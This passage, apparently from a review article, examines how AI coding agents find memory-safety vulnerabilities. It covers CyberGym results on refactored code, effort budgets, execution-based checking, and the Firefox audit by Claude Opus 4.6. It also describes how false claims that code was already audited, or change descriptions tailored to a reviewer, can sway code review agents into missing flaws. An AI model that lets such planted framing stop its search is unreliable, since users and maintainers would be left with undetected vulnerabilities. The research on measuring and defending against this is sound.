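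They drew their edits from a public collection of about 700,000 commits. A language model extracted recurring changes from 2,047 C and C++ commits, such as moving repeated code into a shared function or replacing a fixed buffer with a resizable container. The researchers grouped these changes into 48 kinds and used the 21 most common. A coding agent applied each kind to the test projects. The researchers then rebuilt each project, ran its own tests and confirmed that an input known to trigger the flaw still did so.

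The tasks came from CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. The agents received no description of the flaw. The next table shows each model's success rate on the original code and its average success rate across the 21 kinds of edit. Some averages are calculated from the published relative drops.

| Model and agent software | Original code (%) | Edited code (%) | Share of success kept (%) |
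|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63.3 | 36.8 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53.3 | 32.2 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 26.7 | 17.6 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 26.7 | 17.6 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 16.7 | 11.7 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 10.0 | 6.2 | 62 |

Stronger models still solved more tasks after the edits, but the two strongest lost the largest share of their original success. Task selection probably exaggerates this pattern, since Zhu and colleagues used only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved within 20 minutes. The original layout of each project therefore suited this model, and most changes to it were likely to hurt. They also reversed four of the edits, for instance by copying shared functions back into the places that call them, and success also fell. This is consistent with a selection effect, although the test covered only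 four tasks. The losses of 30% to 38% among the Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models are probably a better estimate of the effect of the edits.

Reasoning helped much more on the original code than on the edited code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 20% of the original tasks with reasoning off and 63.3% at high effort. At maximum effort this fell to 58.3%, apparently because the longer reasoning used up a fixed budget of $2 per task. On projects altered by six of the most damaging edits, it solved no more than 33.2% at any effort level. With a budget four times larger, a gap of about 20 points remained between original and edited code. The gap also stayed between 33 and 35 points whether the researchers used one run per task or averaged nine, so chance doesn't explain it.

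This is the clearest evidence so far on effort levels and rewritten code in real projects. It suggests that longer reasoning does not eliminate sensitivity to how the code is written, though the researchers tested effort with only one model.

### A crash in place of a verdict

CyberGym replaces the vulnerability verdict with a test. The agent guesses at a flaw, writes an input meant to trigger it, and runs the program on that input. The program usually includes a checker such as AddressSanitizer, which stops it when it touches memory it should not. For the earlier table-reading function `read_item`, the agent would write a caller that passes −1 and watch for the illegal read. A sentence in the prompt saying that the function rejects negative indexes would not change what the program does.

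Having agents test findings removes most false reports. Across 14 projects, Wu and colleagues had agents try to reproduce 2,125 findings from their rule-based scans. The agents obtained a crash or another signal from the running program for 644 findings, rejected 1,099 as not real or not exploitable, and left 382 with only a theoretical argument.

Having a model review its own findings is a weaker filter. In the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, each model did this in a separate session. The review helped limit the number of reports, but across all the pairings it also discarded 455 confirmed flaws while keeping 3,979.

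Execution has limits too. Many flaws don't crash the program, and an authorization bypass like the one in strapi returns data to the wrong user while everything appears to work normally, so someone has to write a check for it. Some crashes have no security consequence. Failing to crash the program also proves little, because the agent may have tried the wrong input or looked in the wrong place.

A false assurance can therefore still do harm. It cannot turn a crash into a pass, but it can persuade the agent that a file isn't worth further effort, so the agent never writes a crashing input. Execution pushes the false positive rate towards zero, but recall still depends on how long and where the agent searches. None of these audits tested false assurances on an agent that has to produce a crash, so the size of this risk is unknown.

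Agents also stop early for other reasons. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed on edited code that it had solved in its original form, it ran out of budget in 20% of cases. In the other 80%, it submitted an input that triggered no vulnerability and stopped. Failed attempts produced 7,091 tokens on average, compared with 8,685 for successful ones, though the comparison includes only six successes. Galea Curmi and Wilde similarly describe the smaller models as ending their reviews early under the short prompt.

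Alexopoulos and colleagues studied two widely used code review agents, which judge proposed changes without having to prove a flaw. The agents resisted blunt claims of safety but could be persuaded by descriptions tailored to a particular change.

### Twenty-two vulnerabilities in Firefox

The strongest demonstrations that models can find vulnerabilities provide little evidence about framing. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched nearly 6,000 of Firefox's C++ files over two weeks. It reported its first use-after-free after twenty minutes, and produced fifty more crashing inputs while the researchers were checking and submitting that one. The researchers sent Mozilla 112 reports. Twenty-two were security vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those high severity. In Axios' *Mozilla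 fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla confirms that it fixed more than 100 bugs, including the 22 vulnerabilities.

The findings are real and come from code that experts had examined for years, but they measure how much a model can find with a large search and a reliable test. Ben Asher and colleagues credit part of the success to task verifiers, tools that let the agent check whether an attempt worked. A model that finds a given bug in only 8% of runs will still find many bugs if it searches thousands of files repeatedly and discards every failed attempt.

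Framing stability is measured separately from bug-finding ability, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, telling models about an earlier verdict on C and C++ code swayed Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from the same generation as Opus 4.6, more than most other models. The Firefox project did not compare prompts, so it gives no equivalent figure for Opus 4.6. The researchers could get one by searching the same files with the same budget under two prompts, one of which falsely claims that an earlier audit cleared the code, and counting the distinct crashing inputs under each.
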